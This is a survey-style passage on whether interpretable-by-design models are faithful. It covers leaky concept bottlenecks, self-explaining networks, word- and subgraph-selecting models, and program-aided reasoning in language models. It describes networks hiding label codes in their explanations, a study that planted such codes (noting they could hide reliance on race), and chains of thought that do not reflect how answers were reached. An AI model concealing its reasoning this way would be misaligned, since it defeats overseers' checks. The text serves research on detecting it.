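In the example of four species defined by wing colour and migration, the four-value code fails the sufficiency condition, because correcting "black wings" overwrites the whole score, including the information about migration. A model that stores migration in a separate number, the residual, meets both conditions. If the residual also encodes wing colour, localization fails. The label predictor can then read wing colour from the residual, and a person's correction may have no effect.

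To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of L_Y( f( g(x | c) ), y )

where g(x | c) is the encoder's output after every concept has received its true value. The model must therefore predict the label well when all its concepts are correct. Given the true concepts, the remaining uncertainty about the label is

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

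Training cannot change H(y | c), so it can reduce the uncertainty only by putting more of the missing information into the residuals. This gives sufficiency if interventions do not change the residuals and the label predictor is flexible enough.

The loss doesn't guarantee localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works, and that using a concept value supplied during training is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. An ordinary network trained with L_int but no concept loss came to represent the concepts in the 22 units that the researcher had overwritten during training. Those units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

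The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. The leaky model had those 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled units and was trained with L_int. The comparison model was an independently trained soft CBM.

| | Leaky model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species named correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Mean AUC for the concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The leaky model also responded well to corrections, unlike a model of the same design without L_int. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the leaky model's label predictor and in the independent model's. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 of the five inputs, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if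 the independent one does.

### What the leaky model leaves unexplained

The overlap in weights shows that the leaky model ranks the named concepts much as the independent model does, but not how much of the answer comes from those concepts. An input's contribution is its weight times its value, and nothing limits the values of the 500 unlabelled units. Even if each unit contributes little, together they may outweigh five large contributions. The accuracy figures show that the unlabelled units matter. The two models detect the concepts about equally well, but on at least a quarter of the photographs the leaky model is right and the independent one is wrong.

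A reader therefore can't reconstruct the leaky model's decision from its 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this, but replies that no concept-based model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions if its concept set is incomplete. It's true that a non-leaky model's concepts can't explain why a bird belongs to a certain species if the deciding feature is missing. But the reply is wrong about the model's predictions, because those concepts fully determine them, including the mistakes. In the leaky model, two photographs with the same concept scores can get different predictions.

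Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the claim that leakage makes models less interpretable is often impossible to test, because there is no agreed measure of interpretability. One can easily test this version of the claim by holding the 22 concept scores fixed, replacing the 500 unlabelled values with those from another photograph, and seeing whether the answer changes.

Another objection is that a bypass may fail when the data change. One trained on a single hospital's X-rays might pick up marks left by that hospital's scanner and fail elsewhere, even if the named concepts still hold. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that such shortcuts are a real danger and that leakage can severely weaken interventions when the data shift, but sets the problem aside as a general one because ordinary neural networks share it. This doesn't help someone who chose a concept bottleneck to avoid that weakness.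 The extra units can also memorise their training examples. To discourage this on a dataset with 717 types of scene and only about 20 photographs of each, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of these units during training.

The experiments also show that a good response to interventions does not rule out leakage, though a poor one can reveal it. Parisini and colleagues call performance under intervention the only robust indicator of interpretability in a CBM. The leaky bird model does well by that standard, yet after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected, so it must have been using information that the 22 concepts do not contain.

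Much of this dispute is empirical. The bird experiment shows that when concepts are missing, a leaky model can be far more accurate than an independent one, and that training with L_int can make it respond to corrections. The result depends on where the model stores the leaked information. With only 9 of 85 concepts for a set of animal photographs, a joint CBM trained with L_int started out more accurate than an independent model but lost accuracy as a person corrected its concepts, because each correction overwrote leaked information. How well benign leakage survives a change of hospital or camera is also an empirical question.

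A leaky model can be called interpretable if the word means only that the named concepts are accurate and that correcting them improves the answer. It is not interpretable in the stronger sense that the answer follows from what the reader sees, and it is not faithful by construction either. The weaker sense may be enough for a doctor who wants a second opinion that she can correct, but someone checking why a system refused a loan needs the stronger one. The switchable bypass of Havasi and colleagues partly addresses this problem by letting a user run the model on the same case with the bypass on and off. If the answers differ, the named concepts do not account for the decision of the more accurate model, which uses the bypass.

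## Can self-explaining networks hide information in their own explanations?

A leaky concept bottleneck can keep part of its reasoning in units that a reader cannot interpret. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) displays everything that enters the last step of its computation: a few concept values and the weight that each one receives. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, developed the design from an ordinary weighted sum. A lender who scores applicants with one fixed weight for income and another for debt can tell each applicant exactly what each item contributed. Fixed weights are too crude for tasks such as recognising images, so a SENN computes new weights for every input:

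f(x) = θ₁(x) h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x) h_k(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the value of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its weight. If two concepts have values of 2 and 1 and weights of 1.5 and −1, the score is (2 × 1.5) + (1 × −1) = 2, and the explanation is the two values and their weights. To choose between several classes, the network computes separate weights for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

### How a SENN learns its concepts and weights

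The concepts can be the raw inputs, features defined by an expert, or features learned by the network. In the last case, h is the first half of an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which the first compresses the input into a few numbers and the second is trained to reconstruct the input from them. Reconstruction encourages the concepts to preserve information about the input, and training also favours using only a few concepts at a time. The learned concepts have no names, so the user sees the training examples with the highest values for each one. In one model for handwritten digits, a concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are most common in sevens.

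A second network computes the weights. It was the more complex of the two in every experiment, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints a SENN would be no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore add a penalty for unstable weights. The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each input number, and the Jacobian J_h does the same for every concept. If the weights were constant, the gradient of the weighted sum would be exactly θᵀJ_h. The penalty is the distance between this and the actual gradient:

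L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖

Training minimises L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h, where L_y is the error in the answer and L_h is the error in the autoencoder's reconstruction.

The product rule of calculus shows what the penalty measures. The gradient of the weighted sum has two parts:

∇f = Σ θᵢ ∇hᵢ + Σ hᵢ ∇θᵢ

The first part of the output's slope is θᵀJ_h, so the penalty is the length of the second part, which comes from changes in the weights.

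The penalty reduces accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, a SENN was 99.1% accurate without it and 98.7% at the strongest setting. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend, a SENN reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for a model with fixed weights.

### Testing faithfulness and stability

To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set one weight at a time to zero, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and checked whether larger drops went with larger weights. Removing a feature this way is cleaner than blacking out pixels, which gives an ordinary network a strange image. But the result is largely arithmetic, because setting θᵢ to zero always lowers the score by θᵢhᵢ, whatever computation produced those two numbers. The test therefore cannot show how the network arrived at them.

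The stability test is more informative. For each input x, it searches nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A large value means that the weights can change a lot while the concepts hardly change. SENNs did much better on this test than popular methods that explain a finished network, such as LIME and SHAP. If anything, the comparison favored those methods, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could use gradients to find a SENN's worst cases but had to search for the other methods' worst cases with only 40 or 200 trials. However, a stable explanation can still be uninformative.

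### Two degenerate solutions

Suppose the input is a single number x and the correct output is x². At x = 3, the output is 9 and the function's slope is 6. The table shows four SENNs that compute it exactly.

| Concepts | Weights | Penalty at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x | x | 3 |
| 1 | x² | 6 |
| x² | 1 | 0 |
| x and 1 | 2x and −x² | 0 |

The last row is close to what the penalty is meant to encourage. Its weight on x is 6, the true slope of the output, so a reader can use it to predict the effect of a small change in x.

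In the second row, the concept is constant and the weight network computes the whole answer. J_h is zero, so the penalty equals the full size of the answer's gradient, and training discourages this solution. The formal definition of a SENN is stricter. Near any input, the weights may change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the concepts, so if every concept is constant, the weights must be locally constant too.

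Training enforces only the penalty, though, and a network with several concepts can get around the other constraints. It can keep one concept constant and give it the answer as its weight. It can then use the remaining concepts to reconstruct the input and give them weights of zero. The autoencoder still works normally, so training penalizes this solution only for the answer's gradient. That penalty can be small if the classifier outputs 5 for almost every "yes" and −5 for almost every "no", because its slope is then close to zero at nearly all the training examples.

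Inputs that are either 0 or 1 make this easier. Suppose a lending model gives income a weight of 1.5 in one district and −1.5 in another. Two applicants with an income value of 2, one in each district, get scores of 3 and −3, and both explanations list only income. The weight network can be flat at 0 and at 1 and steep in between, so the district's influence does not increase the penalty. In the COMPAS data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared the explanations for two people who differed only in the race variable. The SENN trained with the penalty gave them consistent explanations, so the penalty seems to have helped, but this is a single pair.

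The third row shows the other degenerate solution, in which the concept is the answer and its weight is 1. θᵀJ_h then equals ∇f, so the penalty is zero however complicated the answer is. The weight never changes, so the network gets a perfect result on the stability test. Setting this one weight to zero removes the whole answer, as the faithfulness test requires.

Only the constraints on the concepts could prevent this, and they are weak. Other concepts with weights of zero can again handle the reconstruction. Limiting the number of concepts doesn't help much either, because two are enough to encode any of ten digits. The encoder can place the digits at equal distances around a circle and output the two coordinates of the digit it has recognised. If each class's fixed weights are the coordinates of its own point, the recognised digit always gets the highest score. A user who looks at the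 examples for a concept might notice that they all belong to one class, but a grid of sevens could equally well illustrate a concept for diagonal strokes.

The formula allows both solutions, but that doesn't show that trained SENNs learn them. Stronger evidence comes from models that select part of their input, where researchers have looked directly for hidden codes.

### Models that select words

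Everyone can read a word, so a model that explains itself by highlighting words avoids the problem of unnamed concepts. In the system built by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, a generator selects words from a text and an encoder predicts the answer from those words alone. Training adjusts both together to minimise

(prediction error)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

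The last two terms favour a few short phrases. Nobody tells the generator which words to choose.

Lei and colleagues trained the system to predict beer ratings from written reviews. For about 1,000 reviews, people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. When the system predicted the rating for appearance, it selected 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in sentences about appearance. For an attention model, which weights words by their estimated relevance, the figure was 81%. This shows that the generator found the right sentences, but not that the encoder used the words as a reader would.

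The generator's choice of which words to show can be enough to reveal the answer. Suppose every review has two words, and the generator may show only one.

| Review | Label | Word shown |
|---|---|---|
| so good | positive | so |
| not bad | positive | not |
| so bad | negative | bad |
| not good | negative | good |

If the four reviews are equally common, each word appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so no single word provides any information about the label. But the generator can predict the label from the whole review and signal it to the encoder by showing the first word for positive and the second for negative. The encoder can then be right every time by outputting "positive" for "so" and "not", and "negative" for "good" and "bad". The reader sees "good" as the reason for a negative answer. The two-stage guarantee still holds, because the encoder computes its answer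 from the displayed word alone.

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) found signs of such a code in Lei and colleagues' system. When they forced it to select very little text, it tended to pick colour words such as "yellow". Most descriptions of a beer's appearance start with its colour, so the two networks could have learned to treat some colours as positive and others as negative. The system was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because drinkers may actually prefer some colours.

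Their remedy is a third network trained to predict the label from the words left out. Training rewards the generator when this network fails. In the two-word example, the network would quickly succeed, because the omitted word also reveals the label: it is the second word in every positive review and the first in every negative one.

Yu and colleagues also built a generator that predicts the label before it selects any words, which makes a code especially easy to learn. The table shows results for reviews of appearance. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and each model selected about eight words on average.

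| Model | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same, with the third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label predicted first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with the third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

When the label was predicted before the words were selected, eight words predicted it as well as the full text, which gave 87.1% accuracy. But the words left out were almost as good, so the selection had missed most of the evidence. The third network reduced this problem, though the words left out still predicted the label far better than chance.

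Jethani and colleagues point out that a selector can also leave out an input that determines which other inputs matter. For example, a lending model might use the first applicant's income if a box is ticked and the second applicant's if it isn't. The selector can read the box and reveal only the relevant income. The predictor can then decide from that income alone, and the reader never learns that the box affected the decision.

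### Separate training and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection

Jain and colleagues describe FRESH, a text classifier, as faithful by construction. FRESH fixes the rule for selecting words before it trains a classifier on them, so joint training cannot produce a code between the two. The classifier can still learn any pattern in the selector's choices.

Jacovi and Goldberg found such patterns. They tried to guess the classifier's decision from the positions of the selected words and, separately, from the selection's length and its numbers of commas, dashes, capital letters and similar marks. On news articles with four possible topics, the second method was right 43.3% of the time for FRESH's selections and 46.8% for selections from Lei and colleagues' design, compared with 41.4% for the full text. FRESH's separate training seems to weaken the signal without eliminating it. As with the positions,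 though, the classifier may not use this information.

Jacovi and Goldberg's deeper objection is about how readers interpret a highlight. A reader may take it as a summary made before the model's prediction, or as evidence for a prediction already made. A model that selects a highlight and then predicts from it guarantees neither. If the selector has already determined the answer, the highlight isn't an impartial summary. Otherwise, it isn't evidence for an earlier prediction, because there was none.

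They propose that the classifier first read the full text and decide, and that the selector then look for words from which the same classifier reaches the same answer. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and accuracy does not fall. In the published results they collected, selecting words first raised FRESH's error by 0% to 90%, depending on the dataset.

This design no longer has the form y = f(z), because the classifier computes its answer from the whole text. The check on the selected words can also be too easy to pass. A two-label classifier assigns one of its labels to any input, so if it labels a lone comma "positive", a comma would count as verified evidence for every positive review that contains one. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many selections can pass, and look for ones that would help a person understand why the model chose one answer over another.

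Testing highlights with an independent judge has a similar weakness. Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X metrics use a judge trained on random parts of the input, so it cannot learn a particular selector's code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately encoded predictions by selecting words according to how strongly they were associated with each label. On film reviews, the judge reached 83.7% accuracy from ten such words, high enough that the metric failed to detect the code. A judge can detect a code more easily when its words are meaningless than when they suggest the label.

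### Networks that select part of a graph

Graph neural networks work with nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Many self-explainable versions select part of the graph, called a subgraph, and present it as the basis for the answer. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested four designs on two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs. They gave each model only its own explanation as input and measured how often its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They then did the same with random subgraphs of equal size.

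| Model | Data | Changed with its own explanation | Changed with a random subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P | Molecules (blood–brain barrier) | 7% | 20% |
| GISST | Molecules (blood–brain barrier) | 29% | 21% |
| PIGNN+T | Artificial graphs (two shapes) | 21% | 57% |
| PIGNN+P | Artificial graphs (two shapes) | 59% | 50% |

The explanations did better than random subgraphs in 11 of 14 comparisons, though several differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. When the models instead received everything except the explanation, which should disrupt their answers, the explanations did better in only 7 of the 14.

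Christiansen and colleagues suggest one reason why models designed to be faithful by construction can still produce results like these. Some of the designs compute their answers from similarities to learned examples, called prototypes, and then translate these similarities into a subgraph for the user. The guarantee of faithfulness covers the prototypes but not the translation, which is usually inexact.

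A second problem arises even when the classifier receives exactly the subgraph shown. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a perfectly accurate model that clearly selects or rejects each part of the graph, several popular training objectives favour the smallest subgraph that produces the same answer. This works well when the task is to detect a shape, such as a ring, because the smallest subgraph is the shape itself.

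For other tasks, the explanation can be nearly useless. One classifier might output "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another if every node has an edge. Whenever both output "yes", the smallest subgraph that preserves either one's answer is a single edge, so the reader cannot tell which rule the model uses. The highlighted edge may also be unnecessary. In a triangle, removing it leaves two edges, so the first classifier still outputs "yes". In that case, the explanation scores zero on a measure that requires it to be both sufficient and necessary.

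As a remedy, the 2025 paper adds a simple weighted sum of node features alongside the subgraph, for rules that no small subgraph can express. When deciding whether a graph had more red or more blue nodes, the combined models used only the weighted sum. Adding the sum raised one design's accuracy from 85% to 100% on one set of graphs unlike the training data.

### Explanations unrelated to the decision

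The clearest evidence of hidden codes comes from *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the same red and blue task but adds one green node and one violet node to every graph. These two nodes are always present, so they provide no information about the label. A selector can still count the red and blue nodes itself and show violet if blue is more common, or green otherwise. The paper proves that such solutions achieve the best possible loss for five published designs, provided that the selector makes clear-cut choices and every graph contains one such uninformative node for each class.

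The researchers first planted codes by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded the network for highlighting irrelevant nodes. They tried three network designs on four tasks. In 11 of the 12 cases, the explanations closely matched the planted ones, and accuracy never fell more than about two points below normal training. One network's accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 42% to 95%, although its explanations consisted of background. A company that controls training could use this method to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race.

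Several existing tests of faithfulness missed nearly all of the planted codes on some tasks. Suppose a graph has more red nodes than blue ones, and the explanation is the green node. If a tester removes everything else, the selector counts zero red and zero blue nodes, treats this as a tie, and shows green again. A test that reruns the model on its own explanation can miss the code for the same reason. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes earlier findings from such tests, in which networks often selected a different subgraph the second time. But where people had marked the correct explanations, the differences were mainly in unimportant edges.

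Azzolin and colleagues' own test, EST, keeps the explanation R and tries restoring different parts of the original graph G:

EST(R, G) = max d(answer for G, answer for G′), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here d measures the difference between two answers. In the example, the tester might keep the green and violet nodes and restore a single blue one. Blue now outnumbers red, which changes the answer, so the test rejects the explanation. There are too many possible subgraphs to try them all, so the experiments used 50 per graph. On the tasks where other tests rejected almost none of the planted explanations, EST rejected at least about half.

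They then trained networks normally, without planting anything.

| Task | Network | Accuracy | Explanations rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Red or blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Film reviews | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% |
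| Film reviews | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% |

The same design could behave very differently across tasks. SMGNN highlighted background pixels when it classified digits, but emotional words when it classified film reviews. GSAT correctly highlighted the shape of the digits. It also had a perfect EST result on film reviews, but only because it highlighted the entire text, and EST cannot detect a failure when nothing is left out of the explanation.

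EST can wrongly reject a faithful explanation if a partly restored graph is unusual enough to confuse the model, so the percentages are not exact rates of coding. But the examples support the percentages, since networks with high rejection rates tended to highlight irrelevant nodes. The researchers had tuned the networks to give short explanations, and allowed DIR to select only 10% of each film review instead of its usual 60%. The results show that codes can arise without any intent to deceive, but not how common they are in networks tuned less strongly for short explanations.

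## What does running a model-written program guarantee?

In program-aided reasoning, a language model writes a program, and the second stage is an interpreter that runs it. The interpreter follows the published rules of a language such as Python and is not trained with the model. In a concept bottleneck or a word-selecting classifier, the second stage is instead a trained network, which can learn a private encoding from the first.

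### From a word problem to a printed answer

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, gave the model a prompt that begins with a few solved examples, each made up of a question and a program. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. Without its comments, the program is:

```
tennis_balls = 5
bought_balls = 2 * 3
answer = tennis_balls + bought_balls
```

The number 11 doesn't appear anywhere, because Gao and colleagues left the final answers out of all their examples. They wanted the model to write the program and leave the calculation to Python.

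The new question follows the examples. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left? The model continues the pattern with a program such as this:

```
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
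```

The system passes this text to a Python interpreter, which stores the four numbers, computes 200 − 93 − 39 + 6, and prints 74. The model does none of the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues contrast this with a *chain of thought*, in which the model reasons step by step in ordinary language and gives the answer itself. In their example, the chain of thought subtracted the six returned loaves instead of adding them, and the answer was 62.

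### Related methods and their early results

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) developed nearly the same method at about the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They argued that language models are unreliable at arithmetic. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A short Python loop will do all 50 correctly. Their programs can also use an algebra library, so the model can write an equation for an unknown interest rate without solving it.

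*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method designed to give faithful explanations. The model translates the question into a chain of reasoning in a formal language, and a deterministic program computes the answer from that chain. The program is a Python interpreter, a system for querying facts, or a planner, depending on the task.

In the system that Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built in *LOGIC-LM*, the model doesn't write a solution procedure at all. It describes the problem in logical notation, and a solver works out what follows. If a puzzle has five books on a shelf, with the blue book to the right of the yellow one, the model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and adds the constraint

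blue_book > yellow_book

Pan and colleagues used four solvers for different kinds of problem. A last step turns the solver's output back into an ordinary answer.

For the models of 2022 and 2023, these methods often brought large gains. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method and model | Problems | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, Codex | School maths | 65.6 | 72.0 |
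| PAL, Codex | The same, with larger numbers | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Program of thoughts, GPT-4 | School maths | 92.0 | 97.2 |
| Program of thoughts, GPT-4 | Financial reports | 58.2 | 74.0 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | Ordering puzzles | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | Chains of simple deductions | 98.8 | 83.2 |

Arithmetic explains much of the difference in the second row. Gao and colleagues compared 25 chains of thought for the original and large-number versions of the same question, and in 16 cases the reasoning was almost identical.

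### What the guarantee covers

If z is the program and f is the interpreter, the printed answer is y = f(z). Running the program guarantees that this program yields this answer on these inputs. Anyone with the program can check this by running it again, without access to the language model. They can also change the morning's sales from 93 to 103 and see the answer fall from 74 to 64.

This assumes that the program is deterministic. A program that uses random numbers, the current date or a live web page may print something different the next time it runs.

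The guarantee also ends at the printed output, and in some systems the model does more work after that. For multiple-choice algebra questions, Chen and colleagues gave the program's result back to the model and asked it to pick an option. One program calculated that two trains would meet after 2.05 hours, and the model still had to convert this into a time of day, counting from 11 a.m.

Logic-LM has a larger gap. When a solver could not run the model's formulation, Pan and colleagues used a chain-of-thought answer instead. On questions from the US law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulations ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer. These correct answers account for about 20 points of the system's 43% accuracy, so more than half of its correct answers came from chain-of-thought.

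### Why a written chain of thought is different

A model that answers after a chain of thought still has the question as input, so its answer may not depend on the reasoning it wrote. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by cutting chains short and asking the model to answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

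Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split in two much newer models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained a small network to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On questions that mostly require recall, the network could often predict the answer near the start, long before another language model could do so from the text. The rest of the reasoning read like deliberation, although the answer was already largely settled. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable more gradually, which suggests that the reasoning helped produce it.

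Models sometimes do use their chains of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into the reasoning of three models reliably changed their answers. But a reader can't tell from a chain of thought alone how much the answer depended on it. When a program produces the answer, the reader knows that the answer depended on the code, because the program would have no answer to print without the line that computes it.

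### A faithful answer can be wrong

Pan and colleagues guarantee that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This combines faithfulness with correctness, which are separate properties. An answer is faithful to a program if the interpreter or solver computed it from that program, but it is correct only if the program also represents the problem properly.

One of GPT-4's errors in their tests shows the difference. The model confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve instead of Dan < Eve. Suppose a puzzle numbers positions upwards from the bottom, states that Dan is below Eve and Eve is below Ana, and asks who is lowest.

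| Translation | Constraints | Who is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Dan < Eve, Eve < Ana | Dan |
| Wrong | Dan > Eve, Eve < Ana | Eve |

The solver works correctly both times. In the second row, every arrangement that satisfies the constraints puts Eve at the bottom, so the answer follows from the program but is still false. Running the program again will produce the same wrong answer. A reader can find the mistake by checking each constraint against the puzzle, which is an advantage over an answer with no working.

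Omissions are harder to spot. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, followed by the fact that Harry read *Walden*. If the translation leaves out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, every line of the program is still true, but the solver can't apply the rule and returns "uncertain".

Mistakes in translating questions into programs caused most of the early failures. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions about financial reports. In 47% the program used the wrong values, in 33% its logic was wrong, and in 15% it had both faults. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct.

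Error messages don't catch these mistakes, because a wrong constraint written in valid notation doesn't produce one. Logic-LM can return a solver's error messages to the model and ask for a corrected version. On a set of expert-written logic problems, the share of GPT-4's formulations that executed rose from 79.9% to 85.8% with this step, but accuracy among those that executed hardly changed, from 80.4% to 79.9%.

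Another check is to translate the problem more than once. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems whose reference answers come from running programs, used two models to translate each problem independently, then added audits and expert review. The paper warns that some errors may still remain, because both models can misread a sentence in the same way.

### The opaque translation step

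Even a correct program doesn't show why the model wrote it, as Lyu and colleagues concede.

This matters most when several programs would look reasonable. Imagine a bank whose language model writes a short program for each loan application. For one applicant, the program approves the loan if income is at least three times the repayments. For another, it requires four times, because the applicant's neighbourhood influenced what the model wrote. Each program is a faithful explanation of its own decision, but the neighbourhood appears in neither, so someone who reads only one has no reason to suspect that it played a part. To find the pattern, an auditor would have to compare programs across applicants, or change the neighbourhood in an application and have the model write the program again.

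Today's reasoning models also write a long reasoning trace before the program. They may solve the problem in the trace and copy the answer into the program. Most of the studies surveyed in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) evaluate only the program, so they miss this possibility.

### Imperative and declarative programs

The bakery program is *imperative*, meaning it lists operations the computer carries out in order. This suits arithmetic, where the order of the steps is usually obvious. Puzzles and timetables are harder because the program must also specify how to search through the possibilities.

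Suppose two people want a one-hour meeting that starts on the hour and ends by 17:00. One is free from 11:00 onwards, and the other is busy from 12:00 to 14:00. An imperative program might try 9:00, 10:00 and so on, test each time against both diaries, and stop at the first that fits. A *declarative* program contains only the possible values and the constraints:

start is one of 9, 10, …, 16

start ≥ 11

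start + 1 ≤ 12 or start ≥ 14

A solver searches for a starting time that satisfies these constraints, and 11, 14, 15 and 16 all do. The imperative program would return 11, but a solver may return any of the four, so reproducing the exact answer may require the same solver and settings. If the people wanted the earliest time, the model would have to state that as well.

The two forms allow different mistakes. An imperative program can describe the problem correctly but search badly, for instance by stopping before it finds the best solution. A working solver returns only answers that satisfy every constraint it receives, so a wrong answer comes from an error in translating either the problem into constraints or the solver's output into the final answer.

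### Solving directly, writing Python and writing constraints

Programs still have a clear advantage when a task is easy to describe but tedious to carry out. Yu (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting and Execution-Based Methods for Deterministic Computation in LLMs*, asked the open model gpt-oss-120b to count the zeros and ones in strings of 80 to 120 digits. It was right 52% to 57% of the time in two tests using a chain of thought, and always right using a program. But it also got every arithmetic problem right without a program, even though each contained 20 to 40 numbers. The arithmetic errors that motivated the method in 2022 have largely disappeared for problems of this sort.

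But when translating the problem into a program is the hard part, a model can do worse by writing one than by solving the problem directly. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared solving directly with writing Python and with writing constraints for a solver called Z3. It tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, on scheduling meetings in a calendar, planning trips, planning a day of meetings across a city, and logic puzzles. Writing a program did worse than solving directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task according to the paper's summary, or 16 according to its main text.

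The four reasoning models account for 12 of those 16 cases. Amonkar and colleagues suggest that training has taught these models to work towards a solution rather than to describe a problem formally. But DeepSeek-R1 and another open model, Qwen3, did better with programs on the city meetings, though worse on trips.

Amonkar and colleagues measured the accuracy of Python programs on the three harder tasks, after the models had had a chance to revise the programs. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, accuracy on the problems with the most constraints was less than half of that on the problems with the fewest. Researchers had expected programs to cope better with large problems, since a description grows only in line with the number of constraints while the number of possible solutions grows far faster.

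They also examined 80 programs by hand. Most of the semantic errors were wrongly stated constraints, and many were trivial, such as a meeting time of 9:16 that should have been 9:18. The models could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no plan. These revisions removed most crashes but could not correct wrong plans, because the programs that produced them had run normally.

Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations, although Z3 is designed for constraints. Later work suggests this result depends on how the model has to write the constraints. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 search and optimisation problems. For each problem, a model wrote one program, which then had to solve many instances (4,577 across all problems). The program could be written in plain Python, in Python that passes constraints to the OR-Tools solver,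 or in MiniZinc, a purely declarative language, using the same solver. Each table cell gives the percentage of instances solved correctly, then the percentage of returned answers that were correct.

| Form of program | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4 / 81.2 | 60.6 / 85.6 | 29.1 / 60.9 |
| Python with OR-Tools | 70.2 / 89.3 | 71.6 / 87.8 | 43.9 / 83.9 |
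| MiniZinc | 52.2 / 92.4 | 54.4 / 92.5 | 30.0 / 88.8 |

Python with a solver solved the most problems. MiniZinc returned fewer answers, but they were the most reliable. Because both use the same solver, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap in correct answers to the models' greater fluency in Python. MiniZinc checks a program's types and structure before running it, so it rejects some mistakes that Python would let through.

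These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Amonkar and colleagues. The models, problems and solvers differ, and many of the Z3 programs that crashed had misused Z3's commands. Wang and colleagues also didn't test direct solving, so we can't tell from their figures whether the newer models would have done better without a program.

Leaving the search to the solver seems safer. When Wang and colleagues also asked for efficient programs, the typical gain in speed was only 3% to 12%. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy with OR-Tools fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, partly because it added unproven limits on the solution. A wrong limit can exclude the right answer before the solver starts.

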